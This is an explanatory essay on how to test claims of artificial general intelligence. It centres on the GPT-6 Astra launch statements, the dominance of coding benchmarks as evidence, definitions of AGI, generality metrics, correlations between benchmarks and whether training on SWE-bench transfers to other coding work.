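# Testing Claims of General Intelligence in AI With Tasks Beyond Software

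## What is being claimed, and why software tasks became the evidence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can handle the range of intellectual work people do, rather than a single kind such as playing chess. Researchers have never agreed on a technical definition, partly because the term combines how many kinds of task a system can do with how well it does them, and these can vary separately. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

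A claim that an AI system has reached AGI is a general-capability claim. It means that the system performs well across the range of tasks people can do, including tasks nobody prepared it for. AI companies often support such claims with results on software tasks, where the goal is working code or a working computer system. A program can usually check the outcome of these tasks without human help. Anyone judging a general-capability claim from these results has to work out how far programming skill carries over to other tasks.

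### The statements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. His other remarks were more guarded. He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked by a reporter whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the account that Siegler quotes.

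According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments under its earlier contract terms with Microsoft would have ended once OpenAI reached AGI. A new deal in April 2026 removed that condition, so the term "AGI" had lost its legal consequences about four months before the launch. Business Standard pointed out that OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim to AGI.

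On September 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived, crediting Astra and the 100,000 Nvidia chips behind its training. Fortune (2026) reported that an earlier post, which he deleted, had put the number at 300,000. Huang had also told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March, before Astra existed as a product, that AGI had been achieved, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* According to Business Today, Brockman reshared the September post and added that the AGI era was beginning whether one dated it to "this model, the last one, or the next one". Because he did not tie the claim to one model, it is hard to check against any of them.

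Days before the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Sources podcast that AGI was at best "a very poorly defined term" and that he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term (Formosa Deportiva, *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*). Yet in August he had told TIME that OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI before the end of the year, and Mark Chen, the company's head of research, had said it was about 80% of the way there. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) noted that no scale exists for measuring such progress.

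The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry's claims, objected to Huang's post within hours. He wrote that Huang had given no evidence and no definition, and that this looked like "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang, as head of Nvidia, had a financial incentive to announce AGI. Marcus then offered ten criteria of his own and judged that Astra met one or two of them.

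Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argued that several of Marcus's criteria describe superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond that of people, and so set the bar for AGI too high. That may be right, but it doesn't affect the complaint about Huang. If Huang never said what would count as AGI, no result could have shown him to be wrong. An older argument of Marcus's is stronger against OpenAI, which did publish evidence. His *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argued that people who announce AGI mistake high benchmark scores for flexibility in the real world.

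### What OpenAI put forward

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that different systems can take the same test. Benchmark scores made up most of the evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that announced the model, but OpenAI also offered other kinds.

| Kind of evidence | Examples from the launch | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Laying out a circuit board, building a 3D city scene, drafting a tax return | Try to repeat them; OpenAI's clips are edited excerpts |
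| Benchmark scores | Coding, cybersecurity, computer use, office work, mathematics, science, abstract puzzles | Rerun the public benchmarks, though not OpenAI's internal ones |
| New mathematics | A proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart (the previous bound was 240) | Read and check the published proof |
| Customers' reports | Praise from the legal software company Harvey and the trading firm Jane Street | Very little, since the companies used their own private tests |

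The announcement has 34 rows of benchmark results, not counting safety tests. Eleven concern coding or cybersecurity, more than any other subject. They include some of the most striking results. On ExploitBench, where an agent has to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tech Trenches found no score for GDPval, one of OpenAI's own benchmarks, in the announcement or in the accompanying system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks. GDPval, published in September 2025, consists of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. It comes closer than any other benchmark OpenAI runs to the definition of AGI in the company's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The omission proves little by itself. GDPval tasks are one-off assignments,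 far short of a job that someone holds for months, so even a very high score would not have settled whether the model was AGI. Still, a company that welcomes the AGI era might have been expected to report a score on the test closest to its own definition.

### Models, harnesses and agents

Most of these results came from Astra combined with other software, though press coverage tends to credit all of them to Astra alone. Those scores measure the combined system's performance.

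The model is the trained network, without the software that runs it. A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It can't open a file or visit a website without tools, such as a code interpreter, a browser or a file store, which it can call while working. The harness is the software around the model that sets its prompts, its tools and what information carries over between steps. An agent is a model plus a harness, acting in repeated steps toward a goal.

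One model can run in several harnesses. OpenAI runs Astra in its own harness, Codex, and on launch day Cognition also put the model into its harness, Devin. Small choices in a harness can change the model's work. For the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions similar to those in Codex, such as avoiding unrelated cleanup and reusing existing code where possible. Harnesses also differ in how they handle memory, since a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and a long session eventually exceeds that limit. Earlier harnesses had the model summarize its progress and continue from the summary, which risked losing the reason an earlier repair had failed. With Astra, Codex can also keep running notes and search the older text. Business Standard reported that changing what the harness let Astra remember raised its score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar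 puzzle games, from 62.7% to 99.9%.

### One cycle of a coding agent

A coding agent acts mainly by writing and running code. It can have very few tools, such as a shell for typed commands and a file editor. When it needs another ability, it writes a script to provide it. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) contrasts this with a simple banking agent, which might have four ready-made tools for reading a balance and for withdrawing, depositing and transferring money, and can do only those four things.

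Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a Python library, where the date-handling function `DatetimeIndex.to_period()` fails when the timestamps carry a time zone. The harness sends the model the bug report and a description of its tools. The model outputs a command to search the library's files for the function's name. The harness runs the command and adds the results to the model's next prompt. The model can then pick out the right file and issue a command to read it.

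Next the model writes a short script that calls the function on a single timestamp with a time zone, and the harness runs it. The script crashes, and Python prints an error message showing the line where it stopped. That message goes into the next prompt, and the model revises the faulty line and runs the script again. If a different error appears, the model repeats the process. Once the script works, the agent runs the library's existing tests to check whether the repair has broken anything else.

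The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or turns. These limits can substantially lower a score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a newer version of ExploitBench that OpenAI built with a 300-turn limit, and 11.5% at similar settings in runs that hit fewer limits.

### SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench

The date bug above is the kind of task found in SWE-bench, for several years the standard test of coding ability. Each task pairs a real bug report or feature request from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, with the project's code as it stood before anyone addressed the request. The agent must find the relevant code, sometimes among thousands of files, and write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A program then applies the patch and runs the project's unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behavior.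 The patch must fix the tests that failed because of the bug without breaking any that passed before. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human developers screened for unclear descriptions and unfair tests.

Terminal-Bench, which dates from May 2025, covers a wider range of computer work. The agent gets a Linux system, isolated from other machines, and a task such as building the core of the operating system from source code with a custom message added, or setting up a server that publishes files to a website. Each task has its own automated checks, such as whether the right files exist, whether the server responds and whether given commands succeed. The checks cover only the result, not how the agent produced it.

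The best scores on both benchmarks rose quickly in 2025, which is now history. By Ivanov and colleagues' account the top result on SWE-bench Verified went from 49% to 78% in the course of that year, and the top result on Terminal-Bench from 43% to 61%. OpenAI's announcement of Astra in September 2026 has no SWE-bench Verified score at all. It does report Terminal-Bench, but in version 4.0, on which Astra scored 57.9%. A lower figure from a much stronger model almost certainly means harder tasks, so the 2025 and 2026 numbers do not belong on one graph. These are some of the coding scores that OpenAI published in September 2026:

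| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% | 52.6% | 19.1% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 72.7% | 67.4% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 47.5% | 50.9% | 53.4% | 43.6% |

OpenAI called Astra the best model yet for software engineering, which is slightly stronger than its own figures support. Astra came first in three of the six coding comparisons in the announcement, and a Claude model led by about a point or less in the other three. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly tied with Astra on DeepSWE but got a third of Astra's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Even within software, a good result on one benchmark is a poor predictor of the result on another.

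### Why so much of the evidence is about software

Software tasks became the evidence partly because they are plentiful. Programmers have spent decades publicly recording faults, their repairs and the tests that confirm them, and these records take little work to turn into benchmark tasks. New faults are recorded so often that programmers can supply a new test at a speed few other professions could match. For example, OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included the older flaws in ExploitBench, so it assembled a set of 20 serious vulnerabilities from the previous three months in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 39.0% on those. Some of the 20 may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so the drop from 100% does not measure only the effect of prior exposure.

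Software tasks are also easy to grade, because a test suite gives the same result every time and nobody has to read the code. By contrast, for HealthBench Professional, one of the medical benchmarks in the same announcement, OpenAI had another model, GPT-5.4, grade the answers and then adjusted the scores for length. Both steps are judgments that a skeptic can dispute. Unit tests leave less to dispute, although they catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

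AI companies would also measure coding closely even if nobody had mentioned AGI, because they sell coding agents and develop software themselves. Anthropic's Claude Code, released in May 2025, was getting more than 4.4 million downloads a week when Ivanov and colleagues wrote. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told TIME that one of the company's research goals is to automate the work of an AI researcher, according to Infobae. Much of that work is coding. At the Astra briefing, OpenAI said that earlier models had played a major role in supervising the new model's training (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*).

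Software is convenient for training models for the same reasons it is convenient for testing them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes an enormous number of attempts at tasks, and its developers adjust the network toward the attempts that scored well. In software, tests supply those scores using only some computing time, whereas a legal brief or a lesson plan has to be graded by an expert or a model standing in for one. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that such clear feedback may teach coding agents to assume they have done a job well if the code runs. They offer this as an explanation for failures they saw in business tasks, but did not test it directly. Even if they are wrong, developers can give a model far more practice at software than at most other work, so a high score in software is weaker evidence of ability at tasks where such practice is scarce.

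Ivanov and colleagues themselves make the opposing argument that office work already takes place in business applications, browsers, spreadsheets and databases. An agent that can write code for any of these can therefore use the tools of jobs that have nothing to do with programming. This is a real reason to expect some transfer, meaning that improvement on one kind of task carries over to another. But access to the tools is only part of a job. An agent that can query the expenses database still has to decide whether a claim fits the travel policy, and it won't get an error message if it decides wrongly.

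## Turning the claim into something a test could refute

No test can refute a claim like "AGI has arrived" until someone specifies which system it refers to, which tasks count, whom to compare the system with, and how well it must perform. Brockman and Huang left most of these details unspecified, and the AGI Society's 2026 review, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, found no generally accepted test that could supply them.

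The review also contains an example of a better approach. Marcus judged Astra by ten criteria from a test he had proposed with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. They had specified that success on at least eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The choice of tasks is debatable, but a system that succeeds on only seven does not meet that threshold.

The claim should also name the system. Within days of the AGI statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. Only the second step is evidence for a claim about Astra.

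### What would refute each definition

OpenAI's Charter definition, under which AGI outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", is a claim about a proportion, so finding one job, or even fifty, that the system does badly wouldn't refute it. Refuting it would take a representative sample of paid work in which people, or a system that needed constant supervision, did better than the autonomous system in at least half the cases. The Charter doesn't specify whether to count occupations, hours or wages, or whether to compare the system with average workers or good ones, so testers would have to decide both first. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated OpenAI's mission in April without defining AGI.

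Success in software counts toward this definition because software is valuable work, but it covers only software's share of the total. A system could outperform every programmer without being tested on any other kind of work. The definition also doesn't require a system to handle novel work. A company could satisfy it by training a system for one occupation after another, and that system might still fail at a job nobody had foreseen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a proposal for judging AGI claims, warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially.

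ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Under this definition, a single counterexample can refute a claim that a system is AGI, though no list of successes could prove it. If ordinary people learn something in an hour and the system can't learn it, or needs ten times the practice, the claim is false. When the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, said that a rapid rise would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After Astra's score rose, ARC Prize called it meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI.

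Under this definition, existing programming skill is weak evidence of general intelligence, because a test score doesn't show how much practice went into it. A better programming test would give the system a short manual for an invented language and compare the number of attempts it needs with the number human programmers need.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing a system with people on ten mental faculties, such as memory and social cognition. It argues that a system that lags behind humans in any one of them can't match the generality of human intelligence. One clearly weak faculty is therefore enough to refute the claim, and finding one takes much less work than surveying the economy. The claimant still has to name a level, such as above the human median, which means matching at least half of the people tested in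 each faculty, or the 99th percentile, which means matching almost all of them.

DeepMind's scheme puts understanding code under perception, writing it under generation, knowledge of programming under memory, and algorithmic puzzles under problem solving. Coding is one entry among many in each category. Repairing a real program uses several faculties at once, so a good score doesn't show which of them are strong. Burnell and colleagues want tasks that isolate each faculty, though they concede that researchers still have to show how weakness in a faculty affects real work.

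A system can qualify as AGI under one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose a system outperforms professionals in 60% of paid work because its developer spent months training it for each occupation, but it needs a thousand rounds to learn a card game that children learn in five. It is AGI under OpenAI's definition but not under ARC Prize's, and its weakness in learning would probably disqualify it under DeepMind's too.

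### Capability and generality

An overall score can hide the difference between doing hard tasks and doing many kinds of task. In 2021, researchers in AI, mental testing and animal cognition proposed a way to measure the two separately for an individual person, animal or machine.

They start with a scale of difficulty, *h*, which ideally comes from the tasks themselves, such as the number of items one has to remember. At each difficulty, *ψ(h)* is the share of tasks that the system solves. Plotting these shares gives a curve that usually falls as the tasks get harder. Capability, *Ψ*, is the area under the curve:

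*Ψ* = ∫ *ψ(h)* d*h*

If a system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, its capability is simply the difficulty at which it stops. Generality measures how close a system comes to that clean step. To calculate it, one first finds the average difficulty of the successes:

*H* = (1/*Ψ*) ∫ *h ψ(h)* d*h*

For a clean step, *H* is exactly half of *Ψ*. Failing easy tasks while solving hard ones pushes it higher. The spread, *S*, captures the excess, and generality is its reciprocal:

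*S* = √(*Ψ*(2*H* − *Ψ*)), generality = 1/*S*

Suppose a test covers software, mathematics, office administration and teaching. Each field has the same number of tasks at each of four difficulty levels, and each level takes up one unit on a scale from 0 to 4. The specialist solves every software and mathematics task and nothing else. The generalist solves every task at the two easier levels and none at the two harder ones.

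| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Success at levels 1, 2, 3, 4 | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Capability, *Ψ* | 2 | 2 |
| Average difficulty of successes, *H* | 2 | 1 |
| Spread, *S* | √(2 × (4 − 2)) = 2 | √(2 × (2 − 2)) = 0 |
| Generality, 1/*S* | 0.5 | Infinite |

A leaderboard of average scores would show the specialist and the generalist tied. A benchmark of only the software tasks would favor the less general system, with the specialist scoring 100% and the generalist 50%.

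The researchers found something similar in real data when they compared how well 48 people and 12 computer programs continued series of letters. Two of the programs, which relied on arithmetic progressions, reached high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that fitted this pattern but failed simpler ones that didn't. The correlation between capability and generality varied across datasets. It was almost zero (0.03) among 496 people solving mazes, but strong (0.92) in a comparison of people, monkeys and neural networks at recognizing objects.

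The formula doesn't account for the kind of task, so a system that failed a random half of the tasks at every level would get the same spread as the specialist. A tester therefore also needs the results for each kind of work, and a scale on which a level-3 teaching task is as hard as a level-3 software task. I expect most of the disagreement to be about that scale.

### Measuring breadth or measuring learning

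In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators should measure generality and drop intelligence as a concept. They find three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that people want systems able to do many things, that some fixed set of tasks can represent all the others, and that a real inner property called intelligence causes a system's successes. They keep only the first. Fixed sets of tasks lose their value as models master them or learn their quirks. They consider the inner property unnecessary because tasks with overlapping demands would produce correlated scores without it.

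They also compare language models' scores on the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, and with their results on practical tests such as picking out names and other items from text. Models with higher ARC-AGI scores didn't reliably do better on the other measures. This is a fair criticism of ARC-AGI as a guide to choosing a model, but it is weaker evidence against intelligence as a concept, since voters' preferences are a doubtful measure of ability.

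Their mathematics has a more serious problem. They first define generality as average performance across all tasks, which would make the specialist and the generalist above equal. They then reject averages for this reason and use spread instead, but the formula they give differs from the 2021 one they cite. Their formula measures how far successes scatter around their average difficulty. It would rate a system that solved every task at all four levels as less general than the specialist, because the system's spread would be about 2.3 and the specialist's 1.6. The 2021 formula gives the system that solves everything a spread of zero, as one would want.

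In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued for measuring learning because developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited practice. A corrected formula would not remove this difficulty. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after training on 45,000 years of play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players below champion level took only days to find ways to beat it reliably.

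Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the measure is the average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much one values each. Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while practicing. Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that neither the initial system nor the best answer to the training examples supplies, so a task that merely repeats the training contributes nothing. If two systems reach the same skill at equally novel tasks, and priors and experience add up to 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other, the first earns four times the credit.

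Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them through the shortest possible computer program for each solution, so practical tests need a substitute. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts the actions a system takes to solve a new environment on first contact. This count reflects experience during the test but not earlier training, so the score means much less if the developer has already trained the system on similar environments.

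*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue replying to Chollet, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. This objection does little to weaken Chollet's case, because he never claimed to have the one true definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the more practical objection that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may only measure aptitude for those puzzles. That is a reason not to rely on ARC alone, though Chollet's formula can cover any range of tasks.

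The better approach depends on the claim. Chollet agrees that plain performance is the right measure when the task is the goal. A hospital that wants its bills processed has no reason to care how the system learned to do it. But a claim of general capability includes tasks nobody prepared the system for, and a broad benchmark can't test that if developers know its contents. Chollet made this objection to multi-task benchmarks in 2019, and Dhar and colleagues don't really answer it. However, their preference for fresh, varied samples over a fixed list suggests a remedy. A tester can draw a wide range of tasks after the developer has finished the system, keep them secret, and record how much practice the system gets, all without taking a view on whether intelligence is real.

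### Three routes from software to everything else

A developer with only software results might argue for a general claim by treating software as a fair sample of tasks. That argument requires a defined range of tasks and a selection method that gives every kind of task its proper chance of inclusion. Dhar and colleagues calculate that averaging over *n* tasks reduces the estimate's error by a factor of about √*n*, so a hundred tasks would give roughly ten times the precision of one. Their calculation assumes the tester draws the tasks independently from the whole range. If all hundred come from GitHub, the tester gets a better estimate of software ability but learns little about other tasks.

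Benchmark makers chose software largely for convenience rather than at random. To support the argument, someone would have to show that agents do about equally well on a representative selection of other work. Anyone with those results could cite them directly, without the software scores.

One could also argue that a single ability underlies success in both software and other tasks. This is a reasonable inference about people, because their scores on very different mental tests correlate. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that help elsewhere. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the things chess involves. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without showing such general abilities. Chollet recounts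 that researchers had learned how to build a chess machine, and that the methods carried over only to similar board games.

Today's language models do far more than Deep Blue could, so the chess precedent is only a warning. Supporting the common-ability argument would take scores from many models, showing that those better at software are also better at unrelated tasks, even among models of similar size and date. Without that restriction, the correlation might show only that newer models are better at most things. An experiment that gave a model extra training in software alone, then tested whether it had improved at something like reviewing contracts, would provide stronger evidence. Even a strong correlation could mislead about a particular model, because *g* describes a population, which can have a strong common factor and still include a few specialists. A model with unusually heavy training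 in software is a likely candidate.

Ivanov and colleagues favor the remaining route, in which code is a means of doing other work. This route doesn't depend on software being typical or on a common ability. It needs results from the other work, judged by that work's own standards, and preferably a comparison with the same model when it can't run code. ARC Prize observed a small example of programming helping with a task unrelated to software, using a harness that let Astra run its own programs. For a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way, others to handle combat and predict patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

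The human players in ARC Prize's study had no code interpreter, so the foundation treats results that a model gets by running code as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A claim of general intelligence based on such results is likewise a claim about an agent that can run code. It extends to other kinds of work only where testers show that writing a program also helps.

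## Checking whether software scores predict other scores

Researchers can use existing scores to check whether a single ability might explain success in both software and other tasks. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 when the models that do best on one benchmark also do best on the other, and close to 0 when a score on one doesn't help predict a score on the other.

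Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes correlations between models' rankings on different benchmarks. The median correlation is 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. A model's ranking in one category therefore predicts its ranking in another fairly well.

Thirty-nine benchmarks make 741 pairs, so researchers usually condense the table with principal component analysis, or PCA. With two benchmarks, the scores can be shown on a scatter plot in which each dot is a model. If the scores are correlated, the dots form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the line along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on that line is a weighted sum of its two scores. The second component runs at right angles to the first and measures how far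 the model lies to one side of that line. More benchmarks give more components, each capturing as much as possible of the variation that the earlier ones leave.

The main result is usually the share of all variation that the first component explains. Suppose that all scores are on a common scale and every pair among *K* benchmarks has the same positive correlation, *r*. Then

share = *r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*

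The first component would explain 50% of the variation in two unrelated benchmarks, and about 3% in 39 unrelated benchmarks. Explaining half the variation is therefore notable for a large collection but not for a pair. The formula also shows that a large first component mostly restates the average correlation, so it adds little evidence beyond that correlation.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

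Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which at the time combined 39 benchmarks into one score. The analysis kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Many scores were missing, so Epoch estimated each one from the five most similar models. This probably makes the data look a little more orderly than they are, since each estimate makes a model look more like the models it was based on.

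The first component, which Epoch calls general capability, explained about half the variation. All its weights were positive, and they differed little between subjects. They included 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; 0.29 for the coding test Aider Polyglot; 0.25 for the main part of the mathematics test FrontierMath; and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified.

The second component was so small that random data might have produced it, and the remaining components looked like noise. The second component's largest positive weights were on tests of agents: The Agent Company, which simulates office jobs (0.42), OSUniverse and OSWorld, which test operating a desktop computer (0.37 and 0.35), and tasks in the factory-building game Factorio (0.33). Its largest negative weights were on two tests of understanding video and images (−0.35 and −0.28) and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath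 (−0.26). Models that rank high on this component are better agents, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their general capability would suggest. The five highest-ranking models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Neither SWE-bench Verified nor Aider Polyglot is among the main contributors to "Claudiness", so coding scores in Epoch's data mostly reflect general capability. This supports using software scores to predict other scores.

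Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) later used PCA and also each found one dominant component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis, a related method, and found one dominant factor, the equivalent of a dominant component.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by the first component or factor |
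|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About 50% |

The shares aren't directly comparable, because the collections differ in size and in how they treat missing scores. The high figures also don't rule out exceptions. Krakauer's data include a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. This may be chance, since some of his pairs of tests had as few as five models in common, but someone relying on coding scores would want to know about it.

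### How much of the correlation is the calendar

Some of the correlation may only reflect newer models being better at most things, as Epoch AI warns about its own figures.

On a leaderboard of recent models, Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the differences between models on the main factor. When he subtracted the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the main factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to about 60%. That is still a large share, so newer models being better only partly explains the correlations. Zhu reports a similar result for model size from an earlier study by Kearns, in which removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between benchmarks on another leaderboard from 0.64 to 0.48.

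Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, three summary scores per model gave better predictions than one. The advantage was modest, about 4% of the variation in scores, and it reversed when he used methods based on decision trees. One overall score therefore contains most of the information useful for prediction, but perhaps not all of it.

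These predictions are easier than predicting office work scores from software scores. One of the four work benchmarks, Terminal-Bench, is largely a software test, and when Zhu hid one of the four, he still used the other three. He notes that hiding all four together would be a sharper test, but he didn't run it.

### One ability, or training on everything

Epoch's analysis offers two explanations for the general component. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all that work at once and the scores rise together.

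Progress in AI has been narrow in some periods and broad in others. The Go program AlphaGo was as specialized as Deep Blue. But early large language models, trained to predict the next word of ordinary web text, beat specialized systems at a range of language tasks.

Progress in software supports a claim of general capability in a deep world, because there it is evidence about tasks that nobody has thought of yet. In a contingent world, it is evidence only about software, and a developer has to pay separately for every other improvement. Epoch sees no reason in principle why a rich enough company couldn't keep doing so. The company's benchmark scores would then look much the same as in a deep world.

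PCA can't distinguish between the two, because it will extract a first component from any table of scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that PCA, unlike a factor model, tests no hypothesis that the data could contradict. Epoch counts "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch thinks that developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, though developers might spend this much even if such training carried over well to other tasks.

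Epoch proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, then checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. They should correlate in a deep world, but only weakly or not at all in a contingent world. Outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual for a model. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

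### A perfect correlation with a 30-point gap

Even a perfect correlation leaves open how well a model does on the second task. Suppose a developer releases five models in succession, with these scores out of 100:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| Another task | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |

Each 15-point gain in coding comes with a gain of exactly 5 points on the other task, so the correlation is 1 and a single component explains all the variation. But the newest model scores 30 points lower on the other task than in coding. If the trend continued, a model with a perfect coding score would get only 57 on the other task. The correlation would also be 1 if the second row were 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, because correlation doesn't depend on each benchmark's average or spread.

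How much the gap matters depends on how skilled people do on the same tasks. If they score 80 in coding and 50 on the other task, the newest model matches them on both. If they score 80 on both, the model has caught up only in coding. Supporting a claim of general capability requires this comparison with people, which a table of correlations between models doesn't include.

The five scores also don't show what would happen if the developer worked on coding alone. Each new model may have had more computing power, better data and extra training for both tasks. Suppose the developer trains Model 5 further, only on coding, and its coding score rises to 95. The trend predicts 55 on the other task, but that score might stay at 50 or fall.

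### Training on SWE-bench, testing on Django

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) examined models trained in much this way. They asked the narrower question of whether practice at SWE-bench improves other kinds of coding. If it doesn't, a higher SWE-bench score is weak evidence of broader improvement even within software.

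They took seven public models that other groups had trained on records of agents working through bug reports step by step. They compared each with the base model it started from, using new tasks built from Django, a widely used Python framework for websites. Django supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so the new tasks gave that training a good chance to help. There were three kinds:

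- In method generation, the model gets a source file with the body of one method (a named block of code) removed, along with a description of what it should do, and writes the missing body.
- In method completion, the model gets the first half of a method and writes the rest.
- In program repair, the model gets a file with one corrupted method and the resulting error report, and has to find and correct the method.

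The researchers tested each model on 359 methods, allowing one attempt at each without an agent harness, and checked the answers with Django's own tests. They added 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming puzzles. The table gives the change from the base model in percentage points. The SWE-bench figures come from the models' developers.

| Trained model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
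|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

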